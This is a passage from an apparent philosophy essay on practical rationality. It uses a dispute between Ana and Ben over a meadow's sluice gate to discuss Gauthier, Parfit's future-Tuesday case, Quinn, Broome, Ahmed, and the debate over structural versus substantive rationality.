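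MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, defends the person who keeps promises in a different way, by suggesting that it can be rational to adopt a new aim when doing so would advance one's original aim. If Ben comes to care about keeping his word for its own sake, he no longer acts against his ends by leaving his guard at home. This avoids Parfit's objection as long as Ben really has changed, though if he could change back as soon as Ana's guard had left, doing so would serve his original aim. On this theory, instrumental reasoning can also sometimes change final ends, at least when the new ones make a person a better partner.

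### Gauthier's later theory

Gauthier later gave up two of the assumptions behind his argument. According to Parfit, in 1997 he dropped the claim that people can't deceive others about their dispositions, and said that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would outweigh the disadvantages of keeping one's promises. Parfit asks what these benefits are if one could promise insincerely without being found out.

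The other change was more drastic. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), Gauthier no longer tries to justify cooperation as a way of maximising one's own utility. He argues that rational people in situations like the prisoner's dilemma should cooperate to bring about an agreed optimal outcome, instead of each looking for the best reply to what others do. A social contract sets the terms of their cooperation. A review of *Rational Deliberation*, a selection of his writings, quotes him as saying that the orthodox theory of rational choice is mistaken and that one "based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation" should replace it.

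In the prisoner's dilemma, Pareto optimality rules out only mutual confession. The outcome in which one prisoner confesses and goes free while the other stays silent is also optimal, since any change would make the one who confessed worse off. Ruling out this exploitation requires some further idea of fair terms, which the contract has to supply.

The new theory avoids Parfit's objection, because Gauthier no longer argues that an act is rational because it comes from a useful disposition. But he also loses the argument that was meant to persuade the Fool. Ben can agree that he and Ana would both be better off if neither had a guard than if both did, and point out that he would be even better off if only he had one. Gauthier has to reply that a rational person doesn't reason this way. That may be the right reply, but it makes willingness to cooperate part of what "rational" means. Rawls had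 counted the same willingness as part of being "reasonable" and had not tried to derive it from anything else.

### What Ana and Ben have to trade

Both versions of Gauthier's theory can remove joint loss, but neither gives Ana and Ben any guidance about the gate itself. Every outcome of that dispute is already Pareto optimal, so no joint plan is better for both of them than any other. Constrained maximizers would therefore behave like straightforward ones here.

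They could still reach an agreement if they had something else to trade. Suppose Ben controls the gate, and Ana owns a hayfield that is worth 3 to her and 9 to him. With the gate shut, she has 1 from the meadow and 3 from the field, for a total of 4, while he has 9 from the meadow. If she gives him the field in return for an open gate, she has 8 and he has 2 + 9 = 11, so both are better off. If they are constrained maximizers who can recognise each other, Ana can hand over the field first without worrying that Ben will then shut the gate.

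Ben still wants pasture after the trade, but he opens the gate because he wants hay more. If Ana had no hayfield, Gauthier's theory would give him no reason to open it. Gauthier accepted this implication and said that animals, and people with severe disabilities from birth, are outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Rawls's reasonable person doesn't look for a gain from each agreement, but Rawls too was mainly describing fair terms between people who can cooperate.

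Gibbard's coherent Caligula shows that rational agreement depends on both sides having something to gain. If his only aim is to make people suffer as much as possible, and his victims want only to suffer as little as possible, their preferences are exactly opposed and no bargain can benefit both. He could be a perfect constrained maximizer, who keeps every bargain that benefits both sides, and still never find one to make with his victims.

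## Whether some ends are irrational in themselves, from 1984

If some ends are irrational in themselves, Caligula's victims could tell him that he reasons badly, even though they can't bargain with him. Hume thought no end is irrational in itself. Derek Parfit and Warren Quinn tried to show he was wrong by describing people whose aims are so pointless that almost anyone would object to them. John Broome argued that even someone who only asks people to be consistent must accept that reason forbids certain preferences. If Parfit, Quinn or Broome was right, there is more to practical rationality than fitting means to ends, but that leaves open whether this would help with opponents as ordinary as Ana and Ben.

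### Agony on a future Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but he never cares about Tuesday's pain in advance. He would therefore choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who feels it, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a calendar. He doesn't want the pain as a penance or to make himself tougher.

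Hume thought a desire could be called unreasonable only if it involved a mistaken belief, and this man has none. Parfit thinks we can still criticise the man. The fact that the agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, and "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational". Parfit thinks Hume was wrong to suppose that reasoning concerns only truth and falsity, because people also have reasons for acting. These reasons are seldom desires. Someone's reason for reading a book, for example, is that it is witty, not that they want to read it. So a desire for something that is in no way worth having gives no direct reason to act, and Parfit calls such a desire irrational. He uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree.

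Parfit condemns fewer desires as irrational than one might expect. He thinks neither loving nor hating cold showers can be irrational. He even defends couples who leap off a precipice at the height of their ecstasy, if they want their lives to end at the best point. He also approves of a whim Nagel imagined, wanting there to be parsley on the moon because one likes the idea. He is most confident in condemning preferences *about* pains and pleasures that draw an arbitrary line between equally bad pains or equally good pleasures.

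Nobody has ever been indifferent to future Tuesdays, but Parfit thinks the case is worth discussing because it is a cruder version of something common. Many people care less about a pain the further away it is. He compares them with an imaginary man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. This man would accept three weeks of pain in thirteen months to avoid two weeks in eleven months, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Parfit thinks that caring gradually less about more distant pain may be defensible, but finds it hard to believe that a pain could matter half as much because it comes in week 53 instead of week 52. He makes the same objection to a man who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his house but gives nothing to those a quarter of a mile further off.

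These comparisons make the Tuesday case seem less far-fetched. But a follower of Hume can still say that all these people are odd but not irrational, and Parfit mainly replies by asking how such a difference could be a reason.

### Street's coherent eccentric

The American philosopher Sharon Street suspected that readers condemn the man because they haven't imagined him fully. She thinks people's reasons depend on what follows from their own values, so she expects a perfectly coherent eccentric to be free of error. Her *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) distinguishes two versions of the case. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises them. In one, as in Parfit's original, the man's concerns change at midnight. On Monday he schedules agony for Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of it. His aims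 on the two days conflict, much as if Ana and Ben took turns in one body.

In *Rational choice*, Ahmed shows how someone could exploit a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Suppose that on Sunday he faces 5 units of pain on Tuesday afternoon and 5 on Wednesday afternoon. On Monday we offer to remove 1 unit from Wednesday if he will accept 2 more on Tuesday. He agrees because he doesn't yet care about Tuesday's pain, and now faces 7 and 4. On Tuesday morning we offer to move 1.5 units from that afternoon to Wednesday. He doesn't object, because he now cares equally about both days. He ends up with 5.5 units on each day, half a unit more per day than he started with.

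The man can see that something has gone wrong. But as Ahmed points out, the loss comes from the clash between his Monday and Tuesday preferences, not from his lack of a reason for them. In Street's other version there is no clash, because he doesn't care about Tuesday pain on Tuesdays either. He accepts Monday's offer, refuses Tuesday's, and has 7 units of pain on Tuesday and 4 on Wednesday. On every day of the week, he prefers this to 5 on each.

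Street calls this person Indy and asks us to imagine that, perhaps through some bizarre evolutionary history, his psychology changes in a weekly cycle, and on Tuesdays he regards pain with calm detachment. Chappell compares him to a monk on hot coals. Indy is equally calm about Tuesday's pain before and after it. On this description, he doesn't obviously seem to be making a mistake.

Chappell objects that Street has changed the case. If Indy were in a dungeon without a calendar, he could infer that it was Tuesday from noticing that he had stopped minding pain. So his Tuesday pains may not be as bad as other pains, and he would have an ordinary reason to prefer them. To test whether he is indifferent to Tuesdays as such, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, from a machine that also convinces him it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, and moderate suffering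 on Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all. If he picks Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's man.

Parfit can agree that the detached Indy is not irrational, since on his view nobody is irrational for not minding a sensation. The case that matters to him is a person who does intensely dislike what they are feeling and had no preference against it. In *On What Matters* (2011), he built a general argument around such people:

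1. Suppose someone knows that they will be in agony. Even after careful and informed deliberation, they have no desire to avoid it, and no other aim that the agony would frustrate.
2. If all reasons depend on the agent's desires, this person has no reason to want to avoid the agony.
3. But everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony.
4. So it is false that all reasons depend on the agent's desires.

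A defender of desire-based reasons could reply that the second step considers only present desires. Parfit's original man will desperately want the pain to stop on Tuesday, and a theory that counted this future desire would give him a reason on Monday to choose the milder operation. This reply doesn't work for someone who will never want the pain to stop. In that case, the argument depends entirely on the third step, which Street doesn't accept for every possible agent.

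Suppose Indy chooses Chappell's machine. While it is running, he will beg for it to stop, but only because he thinks it is Wednesday. By his own standards, he is making a factual mistake, like Hume's fruit-lover. By Parfit's standards, the suffering matters whatever day it is. Most people will probably side with Parfit, and they may well be right. But they rely on a belief about pain that Indy doesn't share and can reject without contradicting himself.

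### Turning on radios

The American philosopher Warren Quinn had a more basic target than Parfit's. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), he imagines having a strange disposition to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else, and he sees nothing good in a radio being on or bad in its being off. Quinn thinks this disposition clearly doesn't give him even a weak reason to turn on a radio.

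If Quinn is right, a desire can't justify an action just by pushing someone towards it. This also casts doubt on reasons to take the means to an end, which are the reasons instrumentalists rely on most. Suppose the man can reach a radio only by climbing through a window. If his disposition gives him no reason to turn the radio on, it is hard to see how it could give him a reason to climb. Quinn concludes that people need to see something good in what they pursue, and that practical reasoning must therefore consider both what is good and how to get it.

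One might reply that a bare disposition isn't a desire. Desires usually come with feelings, such as pleasure in the thought of getting something, and if silent radios upset the man, he would have a reason to turn them on. Parfit agrees that he would have a reason, but in *Rationality and Reasons* he says that the desire itself never provides it. Having a desire can make it true that fulfilling it would be pleasant, or that leaving it unfulfilled would be distressing or distracting, and these facts provide the reasons. He had given a similar account of claustrophobia in 1984. Someone who knows that a small room is safe may irrationally want to get out of it, but they have a reason to leave because they intensely dislike being there.

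A follower of Hume can answer that intense dislike is also one of the person's own attitudes, so the reason still comes from the person. This seems a fair answer about radios and small rooms, but it works less well for aims that have little to do with the agent's comfort. If Ana wants the marsh birds to survive after her death, she thinks the birds are worth saving, not that the point of saving them is to spare her some distress now. Parfit says that his view and desire-based views disagree most deeply over whether people have reasons of this sort to *have* their desires.

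Quinn's example is less effective against someone whose claim is only about rationality. An instrumentalist can concede that the man has no reason to turn on radios but deny that he is irrational, just as someone can have no reason to hum without being irrational for humming. Parfit's tolerance for whims makes this reply easier. If the man said he liked the idea of a world full of working radios, he would seem no less rational than someone who wants parsley on the moon.

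### Maurice's holidays

Parfit and Quinn appeal to people's reactions to strange cases, which an opponent may not share. Broome tried to start from something his opponents already accept. In *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993), he considers a moderate follower of Hume, who holds that people may rationally want anything as long as their preferences are consistent. This Humean might, for example, require transitivity and condemn anyone whose preferences are circular. Broome's character Maurice seems to have such preferences.

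| Maurice chooses between | He prefers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rome and mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Home and Rome | Home | Sightseeing bores him |
| Mountaineering and home | Mountaineering | He thinks it cowardly to stay at home |

Maurice can defend himself by saying there are two ways of staying at home. If the alternative is Rome, he just stays at home. If the alternative is mountaineering, he stays at home after refusing the mountains, which makes him a coward. If these count as separate outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular. He ranks plain staying at home first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward last.

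Most of us would let Maurice make this distinction, but anyone can do the same. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. They can say that an apple taken instead of a banana is a different outcome from an apple refused for a cherry, and likewise for the other fruits. There are then six outcomes, each appearing in only one of the three comparisons, so the preferences can't form a circle. If people may always redescribe outcomes like this, no one's choices ever violate transitivity.

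To stop this, one has to hold that some differences don't justify a preference. Perhaps it is rational to care about having been a coward but not about which fruit one turned down. Broome calls such rules rational requirements of indifference. They limit what people may want, so a moderate follower of Hume can't accept them. But without them, the moderate's demand for consistency doesn't constrain what people choose. The same problem arises for independence. Someone with the Allais preferences can say that drawing a blank ticket after passing up a certain $2,400 is worse than drawing one when no prize was certain.

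An instrumentalist could let Maurice decide which differences count, without reason having to tell him what to mind. If he minds being a coward, there are two ways of staying at home, and if he doesn't, there is only one and his preferences are circular. Broome objects that Maurice could never choose between the two ways, because one involves refusing a chance to go mountaineering and the other is possible only when he has no such chance. So his choices don't directly reveal whether he prefers one to the other.

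This is a serious problem for economists who take preferences to be only dispositions to choose, but it matters less to anyone who thinks that people can know what they care about. Maurice may feel ashamed when he turns down the mountains, and he may throw away a climbing club's letter unopened so that he has nothing to refuse. The reply therefore seems good enough to keep transitivity as a test of sincerity, since someone who admits that he doesn't care what he turned down can't use it to show that his preferences aren't circular. But anyone can pass this test by caring about enough small differences.

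Alternatively, instrumentalists can stop insisting on transitivity. Thoma argues that we should judge people's choices by their more basic desires for particular features of outcomes, rather than by their preferences between complete outcomes. On this view, Maurice fails by his own standards if he pays for a series of swaps and finishes where he began, because he wanted the money and got nothing for it. But he could prevent this without permanently making his preferences transitive, either by declining one of the swaps or by changing his preferences for a while.

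### Choices that nobody could talk you out of

Ahmed also gives up transitivity but keeps some limits on ends. He looks for a standard of rationality that would give irrational people a reason to change, one they could recognise if they were intelligent enough. He proposes that a person's choices are rational if no sequence of them could lead to an outcome the person would not have chosen at the start from everything available.

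His main example is a choice of dinner. Restaurant A offers egg sandwiches, ham sandwiches and tuna sandwiches. Restaurant B offers ham sandwiches, salad and tuna sandwiches. Suppose a diner is equally willing to go to either. They order ham if salad is on the menu and tuna if it isn't. Yet if they could choose from all four dishes at once, they would accept only ham or salad. Ahmed represents this as follows:

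- *T* is the sequence of decisions, here the choice of a restaurant and then of a dish: {{egg, ham, tuna}, {ham, salad, tuna}}.
- *T*\* is the set of all the outcomes available in *T*: {egg, ham, salad, tuna}.
- *C*(*T*\*) is the set of outcomes the diner would accept in a straight choice from all of these: {ham, salad}.
- *C*\*(*T*) is the set of outcomes that the diner's own choices may lead to: tuna at A and ham at B, or {ham, tuna}.

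Choices are rational if *C*\*(*T*) ⊆ *C*(*T*\*) for every possible *T*, meaning that the person would have accepted at the start every outcome their choices may lead to. The diner's choices fail this test because tuna is in the first set but not the second. Without any deception or bad luck, their own choices may give them a dinner they didn't want. In this case, they can avoid the problem by always going to B.

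Sometimes no such solution is available. A guest might always take the larger of two amounts of wine, but want exactly one glass when choosing between none, one and two. The host offers one glass, then a second if the guest accepts the first. If the guest refuses the first glass, they get none. If they accept it, they will then choose between one glass and two, and take two. They can't get the single glass they wanted by planning differently unless their tastes change. A guest who foresaw this would be glad if the host promised in advance to pour only one glass.

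Because no means could suit these ends, Ahmed calls the ends themselves irrational. In his general test, someone divides the available outcomes among several menus, which may overlap. A person's ends are rational if, for every set of outcomes and every such division, there is at least one menu from which they would take only outcomes they would also have accepted from the whole set. For example, if Ana's ends are rational and she would take a wet meadow over a dry one and over a half-flooded one, she must be willing to take it when all three are available.

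Maurice can pass this test without distinguishing two ways of staying at home. Suppose that, with all three holidays available, he would be content with home or Rome but not with mountaineering. However we divide the holidays into menus, at least one menu includes Rome. From that menu he will choose Rome, or home if it is also there, and he is content with both. But he fails the test if he would be content only with Rome, because we could put home and Rome on one menu and mountaineering on another. He would then choose home from the first and mountaineering from the second. Ahmed's definition therefore permits a circle of three only for someone who would be content with at least two of the options.

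A travel agent might still hope to profit from Maurice, who starts with a holiday at home. On each of three mornings, the agent offers to exchange Maurice's current holiday for the one he prefers to it, for one euro. If Maurice accepts every offer, he gets mountaineering, then Rome, then home again, and has lost three euros. He will accept them all even if he reasons back from the last morning to the first, as game theorists recommend. Ahmed argues that Maurice should instead consider all the possible results together. Suppose he would be content with any of them except home at a cost of three euros. He can be certain of avoiding that result by refusing the first offer, without changing his preferences between the holidays.

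Ahmed treats another of Quinn's puzzles in the same way. Each week for a hundred weeks, a man is offered $10,000 to accept a permanent increase in pain too small to notice. Every increase seems worth accepting, but if he accepts them all, he ends up a millionaire in constant agony, which he would never have chosen at the start. Standard theories imply that his tastes are incoherent. Ahmed thinks they are natural and can be rational, as long as the man refuses at some point.

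Ahmed's definition permits circular preferences, but when he extends it to uncertain outcomes, it excludes preferences of the same form as the Allais preferences. He finds this combination odd. The definition also depends on which outcomes count as the same, as Broome would point out. The wine drinker could say that two glasses poured one at a time differ from two glasses chosen at once. Ahmed only wants to criticise people by their own standards, so he can allow this if the drinker really cares about the difference.

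Consistent indifference to Tuesdays passes Ahmed's test. He compares it with preferring the taste of avocado to broccoli, for which nobody needs a reason. The comparison misses Parfit's point, because Parfit had already set aside likes and dislikes of this kind. The Tuesday man gets more of what he dislikes, whereas someone who eats avocado gets a taste they enjoy. Ahmed's better reply is that lacking a reason to keep a pattern of choices is different from having a reason to change it. Parfit thinks the agony itself is the reason to change, and Ahmed answers that this wouldn't move the man. Both can be right, since people sometimes have reasons they can't be brought to see. Ahmed assumes, without defending it, that rationality must be able to persuade, and presents his essay as working out what follows.

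### Ends that pass and still conflict

Ana and Ben pass all these tests. She can say what is good about marsh birds and he can say what is good about cattle, so neither is like Quinn's man. Neither cares more or less about an outcome because of an arbitrary date. Each chooses according to a fixed ranking of outcomes, which is more than Ahmed requires. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) defends the view that a set of attitudes is coherent, roughly, if they can all logically be satisfied together. Ana's attitudes meet this condition on their own, and so do Ben's.

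Excluding some ends as irrational would make a difference if Ana's or Ben's end were one of them. Suppose Ben did not care about pasture and was merely disposed to shut any sluice gate he saw open. If Quinn is right, this disposition would give him no reason to shut Ana's gate, so her reason to open it would be unopposed. He would presumably go on shutting it, but she could call him unreasonable without assuming that wetlands are better than pasture.

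It is less clear whether these arguments show that Caligula is irrational. He passes Ahmed's test, because he always chooses whatever causes the most suffering. Parfit says it is irrational to want something worth avoiding, and the agony of Caligula's victims is worth avoiding for them. To call his aim irrational, Parfit would have to add that their agony is also worth avoiding from Caligula's point of view. In 1984 Parfit left open whether reason requires people to care about one another's needs, and said that a complete lack of concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational.

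A theory like Parfit's could in principle do more than exclude the worst ends. In 2001 he said that the strength of people's reasons depends on how good it would be to achieve what they want. If a wetland would be better than a pasture, Ben too would have more reason to open the gate than to shut it. But this requires comparing marsh birds with cattle, and Broome's doubts about an exact scale for different sorts of goods also apply here. If neither end is better, or if they are too different to rank, one may rationally pursue either.

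Even if there were one rationally correct concern, people who had it could still conflict. Bloggs and Jones could each care equally about his own pain on every day of the week, as Parfit recommends, and still fight over the medicine.

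## Coherence and reasons as two meanings of "rational", from 2005

Part of the dispute between Parfit and Ahmed over the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays may be about the word "rational". Parfit asked whether the man has any reason for his preference, and Ahmed asked whether the man's choices fail by his own standards. Much of the work on rationality since 2005 treats these as separate questions. If they are separate, asking whether Ana and Ben are both rational also means asking two questions.

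Structural rationality is coherence among a person's own attitudes, such as beliefs, intentions and preferences. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons for and against particular ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), by Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip, gives examples of failing at each. Someone is incoherent if they intend to buy groceries today and believe they must get on their bike now to do so, but don't intend to get on it. We can tell this without knowing whether they need groceries. Someone who bets their life savings on a horse may be coherent, so to criticise them we have to say what is wrong with the bet.

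In the original question, Ana and Ben are both coherent, since each takes suitable means to an end. But which of them should give way depends on reasons. If coherence and reasons are different standards, the fact that both are coherent can't settle who should give way.

### The madman and the button

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman who intends to start a nuclear war, which is his strongest desire. He knows that intending to press a certain button is necessary and sufficient for starting it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes cohere. On a desire-based theory of reasons, people ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest desires, so he also ought to press it. On a value-based theory, people's reasons depend on what is worth achieving, whatever they want, so he presumably ought not to. Everyone would be better off if he still intended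 to start the war but couldn't bring himself to intend to press the button, though his attitudes would then be less coherent.

The two standards can yield different results even on a desire-based theory. Suppose a man wants above all to be healthy but intends, out of habit, to smoke. Intending to light up fits his intention to smoke, but the theory implies that he ought not to light up.

People have sometimes argued for desire-based theories by moving from the standard of coherence to the standard of reasons. They say it is irrational not to take the means to one's ends, so anyone who doesn't take them is ignoring a reason, and people's reasons must therefore depend on their ends. In *Impartial Reason* (1983), the American philosopher Stephen Darwall accepted the premise but not the inference. A murderer who won't pick up the weapon his plan requires is incoherent, but he may not be ignoring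 any reason to pick it up.

A rule about taking the means to one's ends can't supply reasons for those ends. Instrumentalists who want to make a claim about reasons therefore have to add a premise, usually that desires provide reasons, which the rule itself doesn't establish.

### Two ways to state the means-end requirement

Philosophers disagree about how to state the requirement itself. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, uses a version of the first of these forms:

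- *Wide scope.* Rationality requires that (if you intend an end, and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then you intend that means).
- *Narrow scope.* If you intend an end, and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then rationality requires you to intend that means.

"Scope" refers to how much of the sentence the word "requires" applies to. You can satisfy the wide form by intending the means, giving up the end or giving up the belief, but you can satisfy the narrow form only by intending the means.

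The belief has to be that *intending* the means is necessary. A dentist may know that she can't pull a tooth without causing pain, but she doesn't have to intend the pain, because it will come anyway. She does have to intend to use her instruments.

The narrow form seems to license wicked means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is someone who wants to stay in power:

1. A ruler intends to stay in power, and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival.
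2. By the narrow form, rationality requires him to intend to kill his rival.
3. People ought to do what rationality requires.
4. So he ought to intend to kill his rival.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because the ruler seems to create a justification for murder merely by adopting an end. The wide form blocks the second step. It requires him to intend the killing, give up his ambition, or change his mind about what achieving it requires, without specifying which. One can also keep the narrow form and reject the third step, as the American philosopher Niko Kolodny did in 2005.

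Supporters of the narrow form object that the wide form wrongly treats the three ways out alike. Suppose the ruler can't face the killing, so he talks himself into believing that his rival is harmless. He now satisfies the wide form, but only through wishful thinking. The usual reply is that a separate rule forbids forming beliefs this way, which seems good enough.

The case is harder if the ruler can't change his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, if both his ambition and his belief are fixed, he can satisfy the wide form only by intending to kill. If people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, it follows that he ought to intend to kill after all. The American philosopher Michael Bratman answers that people have reason to be coherent because they have reason to govern themselves, and that this reason lapses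 when someone can't revise an end. But a ruler who doesn't know that his ambition is fixed might think it over carefully and decide to go ahead, which looks very much like governing himself.

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, raises a more general problem. If the ruler has a reason to *either* drop his ambition *or* intend the killing, he would comply with it by doing either, so he has a reason to do each, though not to do both. One of these is a reason to intend murder. John Broome replied that a hungry person has a reason to relieve his hunger, and could do so by eating a sandwich or by killing himself, but surely has no reason to kill himself. Raz can say that the hungry person does have such a reason, and that this sounds absurd only because nobody would bother to mention a reason so heavily outweighed. This reply doesn't help Raz much, because a defender of the wide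 form could say the same about the ruler's reason to intend the killing.

The arguments about fixed ambitions and about either-or reasons both assume that people ought, or have reason, to be coherent. If the wide form only describes what coherence is, the ruler can't use it to justify anything. I think that is the best way to understand the wide form, but then it's unclear why anyone should care about being coherent.

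### Whether coherence matters in its own right

Raz thinks that reasons to take means come from the value of what the means would achieve, whether or not the agent is pursuing it. He imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and has a two-year-old child to look after. She has a reason to feed the child and therefore a reason to buy food, although feeding the child isn't one of her ends. A would-be murderer, by contrast, can't give himself a reason to buy poison by deciding to kill someone.

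There still seems to be something wrong with a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows that she must make an offer, and says she never intends to make one. Raz agrees, but he thinks the fault is in how her mind is working. She may be weak-willed or a chronic ditherer, and these faults aren't specific to reasoning about means. A teacher may be too weak-willed to care about teaching well, even though he believes he ought to, or he may care but be too weak-willed to write the comments his students need. Raz concludes that the same standards govern reasoning about ends and about means, so a separate "instrumental rationality" is a myth. He also doesn't think people have a reason to avoid contradictory beliefs as such. Finding a contradiction among your beliefs tells you that at least one of them is false, and Raz replies "Big deal!" because we all knew already that some of our beliefs are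 false.

Sobel replied the same year in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* that Raz's examples support a milder conclusion. In each, someone fails to follow their own advice about means or about which ends to adopt. We could widen the idea of instrumental rationality to cover both kinds of advice, and it would still differ from being good at finding out what is valuable. Sobel compares this difference to the one between an invalid argument and a valid argument with false premises. This seems right to me, and what he describes is close to what others call structural rationality.

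Kolodny's doubt applies to coherence of every kind. Suppose Ana intends to open the gate, believes she must intend to turn the wheel, and doesn't intend to turn it. She may have reasons to open the gate or to leave it alone, but Kolodny doubts that she has a further reason just to make her attitudes fit together. Evidence supports beliefs, and the worth of an action supports intentions, but a reason to be coherent would have to bear on both at once. A general tendency to be coherent may be useful, but, as with Korsgaard's argument, that gives her no reason to be coherent on this occasion, when she might even become coherent by giving up the one attitude she was right to have.

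Kolodny explains the apparent authority of coherence by what people already believe about their reasons. When we tell Ana that rationality requires her to turn the wheel, we are pointing out something she already thinks she has reason to do. This explanation works for only some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up the plan. Instead, she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary to carry out the plan. She goes against her own judgement about her reasons, yet she seems to satisfy *some* requirement by taking the means.

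Kiesewetter goes further than Kolodny and tries to do without structural requirements altogether. On his view, a combination of attitudes is incoherent if having it guarantees that at least one of them goes against the person's reasons. For example, nobody's evidence could adequately support both believing that the gate is open and believing that it isn't, so someone who believes both must be ignoring some of their evidence. He finds it unclear how something could be a requirement if people may have no reason to comply with it. He argues that it doesn't help to say that incoherent people go against reasons they *think* they have, and a reviewer of his book *The Normativity of Rationality* found this argument convincing.

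The main difficulty for Kiesewetter is optional ends. Suppose your reasons permit but don't require you to go to the supermarket. They then seem to permit you not to get on your bike. If you intend to go, believe that you must get on your bike to do so, and don't intend to get on it, each attitude is acceptable by itself but the combination isn't. Kiesewetter answers that you have a reason not to keep an intention you won't carry out, because it is likely to waste time and effort. That is often true, but it seems too minor to explain what is wrong here, since you would be just as incoherent if the intention wasted neither.

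Worsnip accepts both kinds of rationality and reduces neither to the other. Fogal and Worsnip argue in *Which Reasons?* (2021) that structural rationality isn't a matter of responding to any kind of reasons. For example, a baseball fan who honestly overestimates the evidence that her team will win believes more than her evidence supports, but her attitudes don't clash. Worsnip's answer to Kolodny's question is that when two attitudes are incoherent, this is a reason to treat the combination as off-limits while deliberating, much as one would ignore an unavailable option. He defends this position in the book that Kiesewetter discusses in *Review of Fitting Things Together*. In their joint encyclopedia entry, Kiesewetter and Worsnip say that every view in this debate still faces deep problems.

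Some philosophers accept structural rationality but describe it differently. Sylvan denies that it has much to do with means. Someone who knocks before entering your room because they think they should respect your privacy is respecting it by knocking, not using the knock to bring about more privacy. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue that nearly everyone has been wrong to treat coherence as the mere absence of incoherence. Ana's intention to open the gate doesn't clash with a belief that the Moon has no air, but the two are unrelated, whereas her belief that marsh birds need shallow water supports her intention. Risberg and Fogal think a theory of coherence should explain this difference, and they base theirs on such relations of support.

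None of these views makes Ana's attitudes incoherent with Ben's. Even the madman could be coherent in Risberg and Fogal's stronger sense if all his beliefs about missiles supported his plan.

### What Ana and Ben have reason to do

Nobody in this debate denies that coherent people can be opposed. Whether Ana and Ben can both also be responding correctly to their reasons depends on what gives people reasons.

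Suppose first that reasons come from desires. Ana then ought to open the gate and Ben ought to keep it shut, and these judgements are as compatible as they were when both were egoists. If both act on them, neither has ignored a reason, and the theory does not determine who should give way.

This would be true even if they were wrong about the gate. If someone had installed the mechanism backwards without their knowledge, opening the gate would keep the meadow dry. On a version of the theory based on the actual facts, Ana ought then to shut the gate and Ben ought to open it. Both would be acting coherently in pulling the wheel the wrong way, and their reasons would still be opposed.

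Now suppose reasons come from agent-neutral values, and a wetland is worth 6 and a pasture 4, whoever wants them. With the original probabilities, opening the gate is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, and leaving it shut is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2. If nothing else matters, Ana and Ben both ought to open the gate, and both will if they respond correctly to their reasons. Ben can keep it shut and still be as coherent as Ana, but he would be doing what he has less reason to do. If he says he ought to keep it shut, he contradicts her and is mistaken.

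Even then, Ben might not be irrational. Broome describes a woman, Lois, whose fish contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois has no way of knowing about it, so she isn't irrational if she eats it. Many who defend substantive rationality therefore say that it requires people to respond only to reasons their evidence makes available. Suppose the wetland is better only because of a rare frog that nobody has discovered, and everything known about the valley favours pasture. Ben then does the wrong thing despite responding correctly to the evidence, and Ana does the right thing by luck. But in this case they are opposed because neither knows about the frog, and finding it should end their opposition.

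The conflict is harder to resolve if values permit several ends, which Raz thinks is common. If two films are equally worth seeing and a third is worse, I have reason to buy a ticket for either of the first two, though not for both, and no reason to buy one for the third. Suppose wetland and pasture are like the first two films, either because they are equally good or because neither is better. Then, before Ana and Ben have taken up any way of life, each of them has good reason to pursue either end.

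Raz adds that pursuing a worthwhile goal can strengthen some of a person's reasons. Today's run matters far more to someone trying to run a marathon every day in August than to someone who merely wonders what a marathon feels like. If Ana has spent years recording the marsh birds and Ben has spent them building up a herd, she has a stronger reason than he does to flood the meadow, and he has a stronger reason to keep it dry. They could agree about all of this, without either ignoring a reason or misjudging what is valuable, and still fight over the wheel.

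Raz thinks everyone has reason to respect what is valuable, for instance by not harming it, even if they pursue something else. So if birds already nest in the meadow, Ben has a reason not to drive them out, and if cattle already graze there, Ana has a similar reason to leave them alone. That might favour whichever use came first, but it wouldn't settle what to do with an empty meadow.

Caligula gets no such permission on Raz's view, because adopting a goal adds to a person's reasons only if the goal was worth adopting, and making people suffer as much as possible isn't. A desire-based theory has to treat Caligula and Ben alike, since both do what they most want. Raz can say that Caligula, however coherent, has no good reason for what he does, without having to say the same about Ben.
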